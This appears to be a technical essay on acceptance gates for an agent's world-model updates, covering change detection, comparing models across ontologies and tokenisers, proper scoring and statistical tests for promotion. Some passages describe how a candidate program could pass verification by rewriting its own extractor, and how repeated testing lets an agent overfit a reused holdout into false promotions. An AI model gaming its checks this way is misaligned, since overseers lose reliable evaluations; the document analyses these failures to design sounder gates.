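| Old observations | Recent observations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the incumbent is right | Only the candidate is right | The world has changed |
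| Only the incumbent is right | Both are right | The candidate has lost an old ability |
| Only the incumbent is right | Only the incumbent is right | The candidate is faulty |
| Both are right | Both are wrong | Neither model has caught up with a change, or the recent cases are harder |

The last row is ambiguous. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) notes that ordinary scores on changing data don't show whether a model fails because the data became harder or because it adapts too slowly.

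It also helps to look at when the incumbent's errors began. Suppose the agent pushed a door 20 times, and it opened on the first 12 pushes and stayed shut on the last 8. A change-point test compares one fixed failure rate for the whole series with separate rates before and after some step $\tau$:

$$\Lambda=\max_\tau\big[L(1,\tau)+L(\tau+1,n)-L(1,n)\big],$$

where $L(i,j)$ is the highest log-likelihood that a single failure rate can give to pushes $i$ to $j$. Here $\Lambda$ is 19.4 bits. To see how often chance would produce such a clean split, we can shuffle the order of the results. Only 2 of the 125,970 possible orders do as well, the ones with all the failures last or all of them first. If the 8 failures had been scattered through the series, noise would be a better explanation.

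Shuffling assumes that every order is equally likely if nothing has changed. But a door that sticks in damp weather will also fail several times in a row, then open again when the weather improves. The pushes must also be comparable. A rise in the overall error rate is weak evidence that the rules have changed, because errors can also increase when the agent moves somewhere unfamiliar. Mesbah and Wu found this in rooms where the rules of movement were the same.

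Repeating an old action in the old situation is the most direct check. If the door used to stick on 5 per cent of pushes, independently each time, five new failures in a row would happen by chance about three times in ten million. The agent should count only pushes made after it became suspicious, since the earlier failures prompted the check. If the action is too dangerous or expensive to repeat, or the situation can't be recreated, the agent has to rely on the other two checks.

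### Keeping both rules

The agent may be able to keep both the old rule and the new one. A model could predict that pushing opens the door before step 900 and that pulling opens it afterwards. This model reproduces the whole record, and the agent can return to the old rule if somebody rehangs the door the original way. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* supports a similar approach for images, giving the model information about which domain it is in so it can adapt its predictions.

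A condition based on a cause is better than one based on a date. "Push if the hinges are on the far side" also applies to other doors, and the agent can check the hinges next time. Looking for such a cause may show that nothing has changed. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent in *OPINE-World* believed that pressing a plate moved a certain gate permanently. On the fifth level, a second press moved the gate back. Each press had toggled the gate all along, but the agent had not tested a second press in the same way on the earlier levels. A model with one rule for early levels and another for later ones would have fitted the record without capturing this single rule.

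The danger is that a program can fit any failure by adding an exception for that one step. Description length gives a rough way to tell such an exception from a real change. Naming one of 1,000 steps takes about 10 bits. A condition that the rule changed at step 900 therefore takes about 10 bits and accounts for 100 surprising outcomes, whereas a condition that covers one failure takes about as many bits as listing that failure as an exception.

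OPINE-World requires any feature the language model proposes for splitting mixed results to lower uncertainty by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature must also isolate a group of at least three cases in which at least 95 per cent had the same effect. The program's automatic search for features leaves out positions and raw pixels, because these could single out individual cases.

Those thresholds would be too lax in a noisy world. If an outcome is a coin toss, three cases will agree a quarter of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten unrelated groups of three will agree is 94 per cent. The agent should therefore fix the condition first, then test it on observations made afterwards.

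### What it costs to repair a model after a change

*OPINE-World* also reports how much work different changes cause. The experiments used one ARC-AGI-3 game and compared three ways of organising the program. The first was OPINE-World's normal design, which stores the state object by object but lets objects share rules. The second put everything in one large function, and the third gave each type of object its own rules. There were three changes:

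- **An altered mechanic.** Sliding doors moved at 90 degrees to their previous direction.
- **New objects.** Later levels of the game introduced new objects and relations.
- **A changed global rule.** The timer counted down on every third move instead of every second.

| Average lines of code changed | Normal design | One large function | Rules by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered mechanic | 4.8 | 314.4 | 229.6 |
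| New objects | 107.5 | 115.7 | 146.3 |
| Changed global rule | 100.3 | 163.7 | 145.1 |

The altered mechanic was easiest to repair with the normal design, which needed two rounds of rewriting, compared with five for each alternative. The repaired program also predicted unseen transitions in the altered game better than before. The advantage was much smaller for new objects. For the global rule, all three designs needed four rounds, and the differences in lines changed could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and 0.24). These results come from ten repairs per design for the altered mechanic and the global rule, all in the same game, so other games may give different ratios.

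The changes also affect replay tests differently. New objects don't contradict old observations, and the language model had to write programs that still reproduced the earlier levels. But a door that now slides up instead of sideways does contradict those observations. If the agent kept its old door transitions in an exact replay test, it would have to reject the correct repair. The experiment measured the effort needed to repair a program after a known change, not whether an agent can recognise such a change and set aside the outdated observations.

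### Retiring an outdated test

The agent should choose which tests to retire by the rule they depend on, not just by their age. For the rehung door, it would retire the 900 old pushes and keep equally old observations of levers and stairs. The candidate then scores 100 out of 100 on the door and the incumbent scores 0, but a network that no longer predicts levers correctly will still fail the tests that were kept. An adaptive window can also achieve this if the agent applies it separately to each group of comparable observations and the groups are large enough.

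The agent has enough evidence to retire a test if the incumbent begins a run of errors at a definite point, or if repeating an action gives a new result. The candidate's failure on the test is not enough evidence to retire it. The agent should label old observations with the period in which they held instead of deleting them, since it may have misjudged the change or the change may be temporary.

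One confirmed change is a reason to check other old tests, since somebody who has rehung one door may have rehung several. The agent can repeat a few safe old actions, chosen at random from different groups. If a tenth of the groups have changed, checking 20 groups gives about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that has changed ($1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$).

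## Comparing models that describe the world in different terms

A sound candidate model may fail an old test that still describes the world correctly, because the candidate and the incumbent use different terms. Suppose the incumbent represents a game as a grid of coloured cells and the candidate represents it as a list of objects. In the incumbent's state, cell (3, 5) is blue, while in the candidate's, a player stands at (3, 5), faces right and carries a key. Nothing in the incumbent's state corresponds to the key, so the agent can't compare the two states entry by entry. The two models have different ontologies, meaning that they describe the world using different kinds of objects, properties and relations.

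### Comparing predicted observations

Both models predict what the agent will observe next, so the agent can compare them there. Write $f$ for a model's transition rule and $\rho$ for its readout, with I for the incumbent and C for the candidate. After action $a$, the two predictions are

$$\hat o_I=\rho_I\big(f_I(\hat s_I,a)\big),\qquad \hat o_C=\rho_C\big(f_C(\hat s_C,a)\big).$$

The test scores each prediction against the real observation $o$ and never compares $\hat s_I$ with $\hat s_C$. The replay test in MEMENTO 3 does this by checking rendered frames against recorded ones. As Zhao and colleagues point out, programs with different code may make the same observable predictions, and replay does not distinguish between them.

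A faulty readout can make a sound candidate fail, as with the model that tracks a door's latch instead of the door. The agent can check for this by freezing the candidate's state and transition rule, writing a new readout using some of the recorded episodes, and replaying the others. If the errors disappear, the candidate had the right mechanism. The new readout should be simple, such as a fixed translation of "latch released" into "door open", because a complicated one might learn the door's behaviour by itself and hide a fault in the candidate.

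### When the candidate supplies the expected answer

Comparing objects instead of pixels requires deciding which objects are in the real observation. In the formula for *OPINE-World*'s verifier, the program's own extractor decides this, and the language model may rewrite the extractor along with the rules. Suppose a program keeps mispredicting a moving patrol. If the next version stops extracting patrols, they disappear from both the prediction and the expected answer, so there is no longer a mismatch. An extractor that returned an empty list for every frame would pass every comparison of states, although the program would still have to predict the rewards.

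The implementation mostly prevents this, although the formula alone would allow it. When the agent learns from rendered frames, the verifier compares the predicted and observed colour of every cell outside the narrow strip that a program may mask, so a program that ignored the patrol would get the patrol's cells wrong. When the agent receives object records instead of frames, the verifier compares the identity, position, visibility, rotation and pixels of the moving objects. The program doesn't write those records, so it can't remove an object from them.

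The same question arises for the agents in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which also play ARC-AGI-3. They are instructed to encode each grid as the few fields that drive the game, predict the next values of those fields, and revise the model only when prediction and observation disagree. This design needs to check predictions against the grid itself, because an agent that checked only fields of its own choosing could encode every grid the same way and never find an error.

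Using the incumbent's extractor for both models would stop the candidate from changing the expected answers, but it would bias the test towards the incumbent. If the incumbent has no category for keys, a candidate can't get credit for predicting them. Using raw observations avoids both problems but includes details that neither model needs.

### When two probability scores are comparable

The scores of probabilistic models can also be hard to compare, because they may refer to different events. Suppose the agent pulls a lever, the door opens and a lamp turns red. The incumbent predicted only the door and gave "opens" a probability of 0.8, so its logarithmic loss is 0.32 bits. The candidate predicted the door and the lamp together and gave "opens, red" and "opens, green" 0.45 each, so its loss is 1.15 bits. The candidate's loss is higher only because it also predicted the lamp. Adding its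 two probabilities gives "opens" a probability of 0.9, so its loss on the door alone is 0.15 bits, lower than the incumbent's.

We can add the probabilities of detailed events to get the probability of a general one, but we can't reverse the addition, so we can't infer anything about the lamp from the incumbent's 0.8.

The scores must also refer to the same resolution. Suppose a sensor reports a ball's position to the nearest centimetre. The incumbent assigns a probability to each whole number of centimetres, while the candidate gives a normal density centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A density is a probability per unit of length, so its value depends on the unit. The candidate's peak density is 0.40 per centimetre, or 40 per metre. Scoring the same prediction by the negative base-2 logarithm of this density gives 1.33 bits in centimetres and −5.32 bits in metres.

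If both models give densities, we can convert one to the other's variable. When $y$ is a smooth one-to-one function of $x$,

$$p_Y(y)=p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|.$$

Converting a probability density from centimetres to metres multiplies it by 100. If a model predicts the natural logarithm of a distance $x$, dividing its density by $x$ gives the density of the distance itself. This correction varies between observations, so leaving it out can change which model scores better.

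If only one model gives a density, we have to turn that density into probabilities. The sensor reports 10 cm whenever the true position lies between 9.5 and 10.5 cm, so the probability of a reading $k$ is

$$P(k)=\int_{k-1/2}^{k+1/2}p(x)\,dx.$$

The candidate gives a reading of 10 cm a probability of 0.38, which is a log loss of 1.38 bits, and we can compare this directly with the incumbent's score.

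Skipping this step rewards useless precision. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) warns that a density scored directly on discrete data can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood. If our candidate narrowed its standard deviation to 0.001 cm and the sensor reported 10 cm, its score would fall to −8.6 bits, and narrowing the distribution further would keep improving it. The probability of the reading can't exceed 1, so the corrected score can't go below zero.

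The integral is hard to compute for an image with thousands of pixels. The usual remedy is to add random noise, spread evenly over the width of one step, to each recorded value and score the density on the result. *Flow++* (2019) sets out why this is safe. For one value with steps of width 1,

$$\int_0^1\log p(x+u)\,du\;\le\;\log\int_0^1 p(x+u)\,du.$$

The left side is the average log density over the noise, and the right side is the log probability of the recorded value. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) interprets the right side, with its sign reversed, as the number of bits needed to compress the data without loss. So noise can make a density model look worse on average, but not better. Suppose a density is 1.6 over half of a step and 0.2 over the other half. The recorded value has a probability of 0.9 and takes 0.15 bits to encode, but the average with noise is 0.82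 bits. If a candidate density model scores better than a discrete incumbent despite the noise, it is better on that record. If it scores worse by less than a bit, we can't tell which model is better without computing the integral.

### Two language models with different tokenisers

Language models give a practical case of predictions in different units. A language model's tokeniser cuts text into pieces called tokens, and the model gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. Two models may cut the same sentence differently. Suppose the environment returns "the door is locked", which takes up 18 bytes:

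| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 4 | 6 |
| Average cost per token | 2.7 bits | 2.1 bits |
| Total cost | 10.8 bits | 12.6 bits |
| Cost per byte | 0.60 bits | 0.70 bits |

The candidate has the lower cost per token only because it cuts the sentence into more pieces. The incumbent gave the sentence a higher probability. As *Byte Language Models* (2026) writes the formula, with $N$ tokens, $B$ bytes and an average loss $\mathcal L$ per token in natural-log units,

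$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{\mathcal L}{\ln 2}.$$

Since both models predict the same recorded text, the byte count $B$ is the same for both, and ranking them by total bits gives the same order as ranking them by bits per byte. When the texts differ, the byte count affects the ranking and can mislead. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that the same content may take more bytes in one script than in another. In UTF-8, a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and an English letter takes one, so 2 bits per letter is 1 bit per byte in Russian and 2 in English. An agent should therefore compare its models only on the same observations.

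The total itself has a smaller inaccuracy, because the usual calculation counts only the standard way of splitting a word into tokens. If a model produces "door" as one token with probability 0.20, and as "do" followed by "or" with probability 0.01, the word's true probability is 0.21, but the calculation gives 0.20. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that probabilities calculated this way can add up to less than 1. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) finds that most of the probability usually belongs to the standard split, so the error is normally small, though it could still decide a close comparison. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the more exact approach of converting both models to distributions over bytes.

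Bits per byte also includes an advantage from the tokeniser. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. With a larger vocabulary, each token takes more bits to encode, but the text is split into fewer tokens. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The models had learned nothing, so the advantage came from the tokenisers, which are built from real text and give common strings their own tokens.

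This advantage is legitimate in an acceptance gate, because the agent will use the model and its tokeniser together. It would be a problem if we wanted to know which network had learned more. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can meet three conditions at once when the untrained models make different predictions: only the true distribution gets the best expected score, models that make the same predictions get the same score, and untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte does not meet the last condition, which is the least important for an acceptance gate.

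### Paying for the wording

A more serious problem for a gate is that a score on exact text charges for style as well as content. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct answer into three parts. Applied to a report on whether a door is locked, the parts are the cost of giving one of the expected reports at all, the cost of choosing the right report, and the cost of wording it exactly as recorded. Suppose the door turned out to be locked:

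| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Any report on the lock | 0.5 (1.00 bit) | 0.9 (0.15 bits) |
| "Locked", given such a report | 0.8 (0.32 bits) | 0.5 (1.00 bit) |
| The exact wording, given "locked" | 0.25 (2.00 bits) | 0.8 (0.32 bits) |
| Whole text | 0.10 (3.32 bits) | 0.36 (1.47 bits) |

The candidate's total is far better, although it has no idea whether the door is locked. It has learned how the environment writes.

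Schaeffer and Koyejo found a similar pattern among real models when they compared versions of one network trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. A strong negative correlation would have meant that better compression went with better answers. In a second comparison, of 49 models on multiple-choice questions, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenisers came from how likely the models were to produce any of the listed answers, which doesn't affect accuracy. Both comparisons cover models of similar ability that differ in their tokenisers, so they don't show that a large improvement in bits per byte would be worthless.

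A score can't avoid this problem while remaining strictly proper for exact text. If two models give "locked" the same total probability but divide it differently among possible wordings, a strictly proper score must be able to separate them. The alternative is to score the outcome instead. Let $Q(y)$ be the probability of text $y$ and $o(y)$ the outcome it reports. Then

$$\bar Q(c)=\sum_{y:\,o(y)=c}Q(y)$$

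is the probability of outcome $c$, and the logarithmic score of $\bar Q$ is strictly proper for outcomes. The function $o$ is a readout, so the agent must fix it before it sees the candidate. Where there are too many wordings to add up, the agent can ask each model for the probabilities of a short list of outcomes in a set form.

### Scoring a model that makes no prediction

Some models predict only part of what the agent observes. The verifier in Tycho accepts blank cells and reports coverage separately, as described earlier. This is informative, but a gate then needs a rule for weighing the two numbers against each other.

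One way to score models with a single number is to use the same simple baseline for everything a model leaves unpredicted. A cell in an ARC-AGI-3 frame has one of 16 colours, so encoding it under a uniform guess takes 4 bits. A program that predicted one cell correctly and left the other 4,095 blank would need 16,380 bits per frame. If most cells never change, predicting the same colour as before, with a small allowance for error, is a harder baseline to beat.

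The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a record has 100 observations, and the candidate makes predictions for 60 of them:

| Average cost | 60 observations with a candidate prediction | Other 40 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 1.0 bit | 0.8 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Candidate, baseline elsewhere | 0.5 bits | 2.0 bits | 1.10 bits |
| Candidate, incumbent elsewhere | 0.5 bits | 0.8 bits | 0.62 bits |

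Scoring only the first 60 would favour the candidate, and the agent might then replace the incumbent and lose the other predictions. With the baseline, the incumbent scores higher. The best choice is to keep both models and use the incumbent wherever the candidate makes no prediction. This is fair only if the candidate's code determines which cases to skip before the outcomes arrive, since it could otherwise leave out the ones it got wrong.

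### Mapping one model's states onto another's

A comparison of observations can show which model predicts better, but it doesn't show which parts of the two models correspond. The agent needs to know this if its plans or tests are written in the incumbent's terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to map one model onto the other. The paper uses this map to translate an agent's goals when the agent adopts a new ontology, but the same map can translate a test.

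The method applies to models with a finite number of states. For each action $x$, a model has a matrix $T^x$ whose columns each give the probabilities of the next state from one current state. A second matrix, $A$, gives the probabilities of each sensor reading. Subscripts 0 and 1 denote the old and new models. The method looks for two probabilistic maps, $\phi$ from new states to old ones and $\psi$ from old states to new ones.

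The criterion comes from bisimulation. In computer science, two systems are bisimilar if we can match their states so that matched states give the same observations, and every action leads from matched states to matched states. De Blanc measures how nearly two models meet this standard. To predict an action in the new model, we can translate the state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back, which gives $\psi T_0^x\phi$. This should be close to $T_1^x$, and the reverse route should work too. The maps minimise

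$$\sum_x\Big[D\big(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi\big)\Big]+D\big(A_1\|A_0\phi\big)+D\big(A_0\|A_1\psi\big),$$

where $D$ adds up the KL divergences between corresponding columns. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrix sizes in the printed formula don't match.)

Take de Blanc's example of an agent in a corridor. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its old model has four cells and its new one has five. After ten random starts, the best map from the new model to the old was:

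| New model | Old model |
|---|---|
| Cell 1 (left end) | Cell 1 (left end) |
| Cell 2 | Cell 2 |
| Cell 3 | Cell 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| Cell 4 | Cell 3 |
| Cell 5 (right end) | Cell 4 (right end) |

In the other direction, the old end cells map to the new end cells. Old cell 2 maps to new cell 2 with probability 0.72 and to new cell 3 with 0.27. Old cell 3 maps to new cell 4 with probability 0.72 and to new cell 3 with 0.28.

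We can test the map on a move to the right from the middle of the new corridor:

1. The map sends new cell 3 to old cell 2 or old cell 3, with equal probability.
2. In the old model, moving right leads to old cell 3 or to the right end.
3. Translating back gives new cell 3 with probability 0.14, new cell 4 with 0.36 and the right end with 0.50.

The new model predicts cell 4 with certainty, and the old model's translated prediction differs from it by 1.47 bits for this one move. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly restores the original state. This holds for the end cells, but new cell 3 returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

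The map shows where the agent's old knowledge carries over. A test that moving right at the right end leaves the agent there translates exactly, but a test that mentions old cell 2 doesn't, so the agent should restate it as a sequence of actions and sensor readings. Replay can show which model matches the real corridor. The old model predicts that the agent will be at the right end after three moves from the left end, and the new model doesn't, so one recorded walk is enough.

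The quality of the map would be a bad acceptance rule. Suppose the incumbent has a single state, and the candidate adds a lamp that switches on or off at every step but affects nothing the agent can observe. The two models make identical predictions and are bisimilar. But no map from the incumbent can recover whether the lamp is on, so even the best map does no better than chance. With one action, the penalty is 1 bit for each of the candidate's two states. The criterion favors something close to a one-to-one match, which models don't need in order to make equal predictions. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and the search found several local optima even in the corridor.

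### Where no good map exists

A map's failure is more important when one model has dropped a distinction that matters, such as the player's position in the scrolling level described earlier. Lehmann and colleagues prove that if two histories end on the same screen but some later sequence of actions would tell them apart, any state sufficient for prediction must differ between them. If the candidate gives both histories the same state, no function of that state can recover the difference. The lamp was harmless because no action ever reveals it. When a map fails, the agent should therefore look for actions that would give different results after the two histories, and check them in the record or try them.

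Two models may also make the same predictions without their variables being translatable into each other. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a hidden variable in one model must be a function of the hidden variables in any other model that makes the same predictions. They divide the observations into two parts and require each model's hidden variables to explain all the dependence between the parts. The translation is guaranteed exactly when each part alone also determines the variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting this condition, because we can measure it in either half of the container.

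Suppose two sensors each report whether a door is open, and each is independently right 90 per cent of the time. One model explains the agreement between the readings by the hidden state of the door. Another might use the first reading as its variable and predict the second from it. Both models give the same probabilities, but the first reading doesn't determine the state of the door, so there is no exact translation from the second model to the first. If each sensor took 100 readings while the door stayed still, the majority from either sensor would almost certainly be right, and the translation would be nearly exact. The theorem allows for approximations like this. It assumes that the models agree on the observations, so a failure to translate doesn't justify worse predictions from a candidate model.

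### Maps that are too flexible

A neural world model may have thousands of internal values, so the agent would have to learn from examples how to map one model's states to the other's. It can replay the same actions through both models, collect pairs of states, fit the map on some episodes and test it on others. A good fit shows that the first model's state contains information about the second's, but the first model may never use that information.

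Causal abstraction tests whether a network uses a rule by changing the network's internal values. Suppose we think a network contains the rule "the door opens if the lever is down". We run the network once with the lever down and once with it up. Then we repeat the first run, but replace the values that supposedly represent the lever with those from the second. If the network follows the rule, it should now predict a shut door. *Parasite Features* (2026) sets out a strict version, in which there must be some set of neurons whose values can be swapped this way with the results the rule predicts for every pair of inputs. Other versions allow an alignment map, which first transforms the network's internal values into a form where a variable is easier to isolate.

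Freedom to choose any alignment map can make the test uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any neural network perfectly. In its experiments, even randomly initialised networks came close to a perfect match. The learned maps also worked on unseen data, so holding out episodes would not have exposed the problem. Restricting the map to linear functions makes a match more informative, but a linear map may miss a variable that the network represents non-linearly.

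An agent can check whether the map itself is producing the agreement by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network of the same design. If the candidate matches the incumbent's rule 98 per cent of the time and the untrained network matches it 97 per cent of the time, the map accounts for nearly all of the agreement. The same control works for a repaired readout, which could also produce agreement by itself, so the readout for the latch had to be simple.

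### Should a new theory recover the old one's successes?

Philosophers of science have argued about a larger version of this problem. In *Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics*, Heinz Post (1971) defended a general form of the correspondence principle: an acceptable new theory should account for its predecessor's success by reducing to the older theory under the conditions where experiments had confirmed it well. Relativity does this at everyday speeds. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, it changes the Newtonian momentum by about 5 parts in 10^15, which no instrument on the car could detect.

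The best argument for Post's view is that when a theory has predicted thousands of varied observations, the explanation is probably that it has captured some real regularity, even if its account of what exists is wrong. Fresnel derived his equations for reflected light from the idea of an ether. Physicists later abandoned the ether, but Maxwell's theory gave the same equations. A successor that can't recover such results loses the support of the evidence behind them, whatever else it explains. Requiring successors to recover these results is also useful before any test, because it rules out most possible successors.

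For an agent, Post's view implies that every well-confirmed group of observations should stay in the regression test, even when the candidate has replaced all the incumbent's categories. The candidate has to match what the agent observed, to within the accuracy of its sensors, but it doesn't have to keep entities the incumbent posits, such as the ether, or agree with the incumbent's untested predictions.

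Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), argued that revolutions also involve losses. Chemists once believed that metals contained a common substance, phlogiston, which their ores lacked. This explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. The oxygen theory gave a better account of combustion, but at first it could not explain this resemblance. Philosophers now call this kind of loss Kuhn loss. Kuhn also denied that relativity contains Newton's theory as a special case. The equations agree at low speeds, but "mass" means something different in each theory, since Newtonian mass is conserved and relativistic mass can turn into energy.

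Kuhn argues that observation reports depend on theory, which is his most difficult point for a replay test. By his count, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781 in places where we now think Uranus was. A test that used "star" as the expected answer would have marked the correct theory wrong. Scientists with different theories may even disagree about which observations are worth explaining, so a record collected under one theory may omit observations needed to test its rival.

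Kuhn's view implies that an agent should not treat every failed test as a fault in the candidate. If a test requires the amount of phlogiston in a metal and the candidate has no such term, the agent should restate the test in terms of what it observed or remove it. The agent should also keep the original sensor data beside any labels, just as the recorded positions of Uranus remained useful after astronomers stopped calling it a star. Theory still influences the sensor data, because the agent pointed its camera according to the incumbent's plans.

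The two views conflict less in testing an agent than in the history of science. An agent with fixed sensors can require a candidate to recover old observations without requiring it to keep the old vocabulary, which gives Post's principle a clear meaning. Kuhn's losses of explanation are harder to detect. Suppose the incumbent predicts that all the doors in a building lock at ten because they share a timer, while the candidate stores a separate schedule for each door. Both models reproduce the whole record. The candidate has lost the reason the doors lock together, but this will show only when the agent meets a new door or somebody resets the timer. Holding out some of the doors during testing would reveal the loss in advance.

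## Deciding whether to accept an update, once and many times

A candidate can beat the incumbent on a fair test by luck, so the acceptance gate needs a rule for how strong the evidence must be. The rule must remain reliable when the agent applies it hundreds of times.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate predict the same 1,000 held-out transitions. Both are right on 880 and both wrong on 78. Of the other 42, the candidate alone is right on 30 and the incumbent alone on 12 (the negative flips). Accuracy rises from 89.2 to 91.0 per cent.

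Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because neither model gets an easier set. The standard error of the 1.8-point difference is about 0.65 points. With a separate set of 1,000 cases for each model, it would be about 1.3 points, and a lead of this size could plausibly be due to chance.

The exact sign test looks only at the disagreements. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each disagreement is at best a fair coin toss in its favour. The chance of winning at least 30 tosses out of 42 is

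$$p=\sum_{k=30}^{42}\binom{42}{k}\frac{1}{2^{42}}\approx 0.004,$$

so the candidate passes at the usual threshold of 0.05. This doesn't mean that the candidate has only a 0.4 per cent chance of being useless, because that also depends on how good the agent's proposals usually are. If one proposal in a hundred is a real improvement, a threshold of 0.05 can let through about five useless candidates for every good one.

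The sign test works for right-or-wrong predictions but not for probabilities. In the earlier example of a door that opens on 70 per cent of pulls, the correct model scored worse than an overconfident one on most pulls but better on average, so a sign test would wrongly pick the overconfident model. For probabilistic predictions, the agent should average the paired differences in score and compare the average with its standard error.

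### Proving a gain and ruling out a serious loss

A test may find no significant loss because it has too few cases. Suppose the record has 200 cases involving stairs, and the candidate gains five and loses five. The measured change is zero, but its standard error is about 1.6 points, so at 95 per cent confidence the true loss could be as large as 2.6 points.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The agent fixes a non-inferiority margin in advance, the largest loss it will tolerate on that ability, and accepts the candidate only if the data rule out a larger loss. With a margin of 2 points, the candidate fails on stairs. Suppose there are also 1,000 cases involving levers, and the candidate gains 20 and loses 25. Its measured change of −0.5 points is worse than on stairs, but it passes because the lower confidence limit, −1.6, is within the margin.

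Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, combines the two kinds of proof in one acceptance rule, called Evidence-Governed Evolution. Let $L_r$ be the lower confidence limit for the candidate's change on measure $r$. The candidate passes the statistical part if

$$L_r\ge\delta_r\ \text{ for at least one main objective}\quad\text{and}\quad L_r\ge-\epsilon_r\ \text{ for every protected ability}.$$

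Here $\delta_r$ is the smallest gain worth having and $\epsilon_r$ is the non-inferiority margin. The agent must also pass fixed checks, such as limits on which tools it may use, and no score can make up for failing one. A candidate that fails only because there is too little evidence counts as inconclusive. The incumbent stays in place, but testing more cases might settle whether to replace it.

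The margins should reflect how much harm a loss would do, so predictions about bursting balloons need a narrower margin than predictions about a decorative light. Protecting more abilities also makes it more likely that a sound candidate will be rejected. If a sound candidate has a 0.95 probability of passing each of 20 independent tests, it will pass all of them only 36 per cent of the time.

Lonkar's confidence limits are deliberately cautious. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the scores except their range. When the models do equally well, ruling out a 3-point loss at 95 per cent confidence takes about 6,700 cases with this inequality. The normal approximation needs only about 300 if the models disagree on a tenth of the cases.

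The rule also allows for a biased evaluator, such as a language model that grades text predictions and gives higher grades to the candidate's style. The agent measures the bias on separate cases with trusted grades and subtracts an upper limit for it. In Lonkar's simulations, some candidates were 10 points worse than the incumbent, but the evaluator overrated them by 25. Without the correction, the gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. With the correction, it accepted none. But even with an unbiased evaluator and 5,000 test cases and 5,000 calibration cases per measure, the gate accepted only 53 per cent of candidates with a real gain of 25 points. World models often don't need this correction, because a program can compare the prediction directly with the recorded observation.

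### Three errors that grow with repetition

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an agent that keeps testing updates can make a false promotion, which means accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent.

The agent may pick the luckiest of several candidates. Suppose eight candidates are all as good as the incumbent, and the noise in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring one will appear to gain 1.4 points on average. If each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test and the results are independent, at least one will pass 34 per cent of the time.

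Repeated rounds have a similar effect. With one useless candidate per round, the chance of at least one false promotion reaches 64 per cent after 20 rounds. A standard remedy for both problems is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests.

The remaining error comes from adapting to earlier results on the same data, and counting the tests doesn't remove it. For example, an agent might be tested on 1,000 held-out pulls of a lever whose results are coin tosses, so no model can really do better than 50 per cent. The agent submits 101 arbitrary rules for predicting the results and learns only whether each scored above half. It reverses the rules that didn't, so each of the 101 is now right on about 51.3 per cent of the held-out pulls. A final model that predicts whatever most of the rules predict will score about 60 per cent on the same pulls.

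A fixed model would do that well by chance about once in seven billion tests, so the final model easily passes a Bonferroni correction for 102 tests. But it will be right on only half of new pulls. The correction assumes that the agent chose each model without help from the test data, and the agent built this one from 101 answers about that data.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to reuse held-out data safely by limiting what each test reveals. Its Thresholdout algorithm compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The number of tests it can run grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst doesn't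 overfit too often.

They also give a simpler argument based on counting. If all the answers so far fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible sets of answers, and so at most $2^k$ models that the agent could submit next. Suppose a test wrongly passes any one fixed model with probability $\beta$. Then the chance that it would wrongly pass any of them is at most

$$2^k\beta.$$

In the lever example, the agent received 101 bits. To keep the risk below 5 per cent, the final model would need a p-value below $0.05/2^{101}$, or about $2\times10^{-32}$. Its actual p-value is about $10^{-10}$, so it fails.

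Most answers reveal much less than one bit about the held-out set when nearly all of them are the same. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose telling the analyst only whether a hypothesis passed, and stopping once a few have passed. Until the first pass, the only possible history is a string of failures, which the analyst could have written down without seeing the data. A held-out set can therefore reject a number of false hypotheses exponential in its size.

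### An error budget that covers every history

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, bases an acceptance gate on this counting and uses one fixed test set throughout. After each round, the agent learns only which candidate the gate promoted, if any, and not the scores or which cases failed. It can still use separate development data without restriction.

Suppose the agent tests $K$ candidates per round and has already promoted $p$ of them before round $t$. REUSE gives each comparison in that round an error budget of

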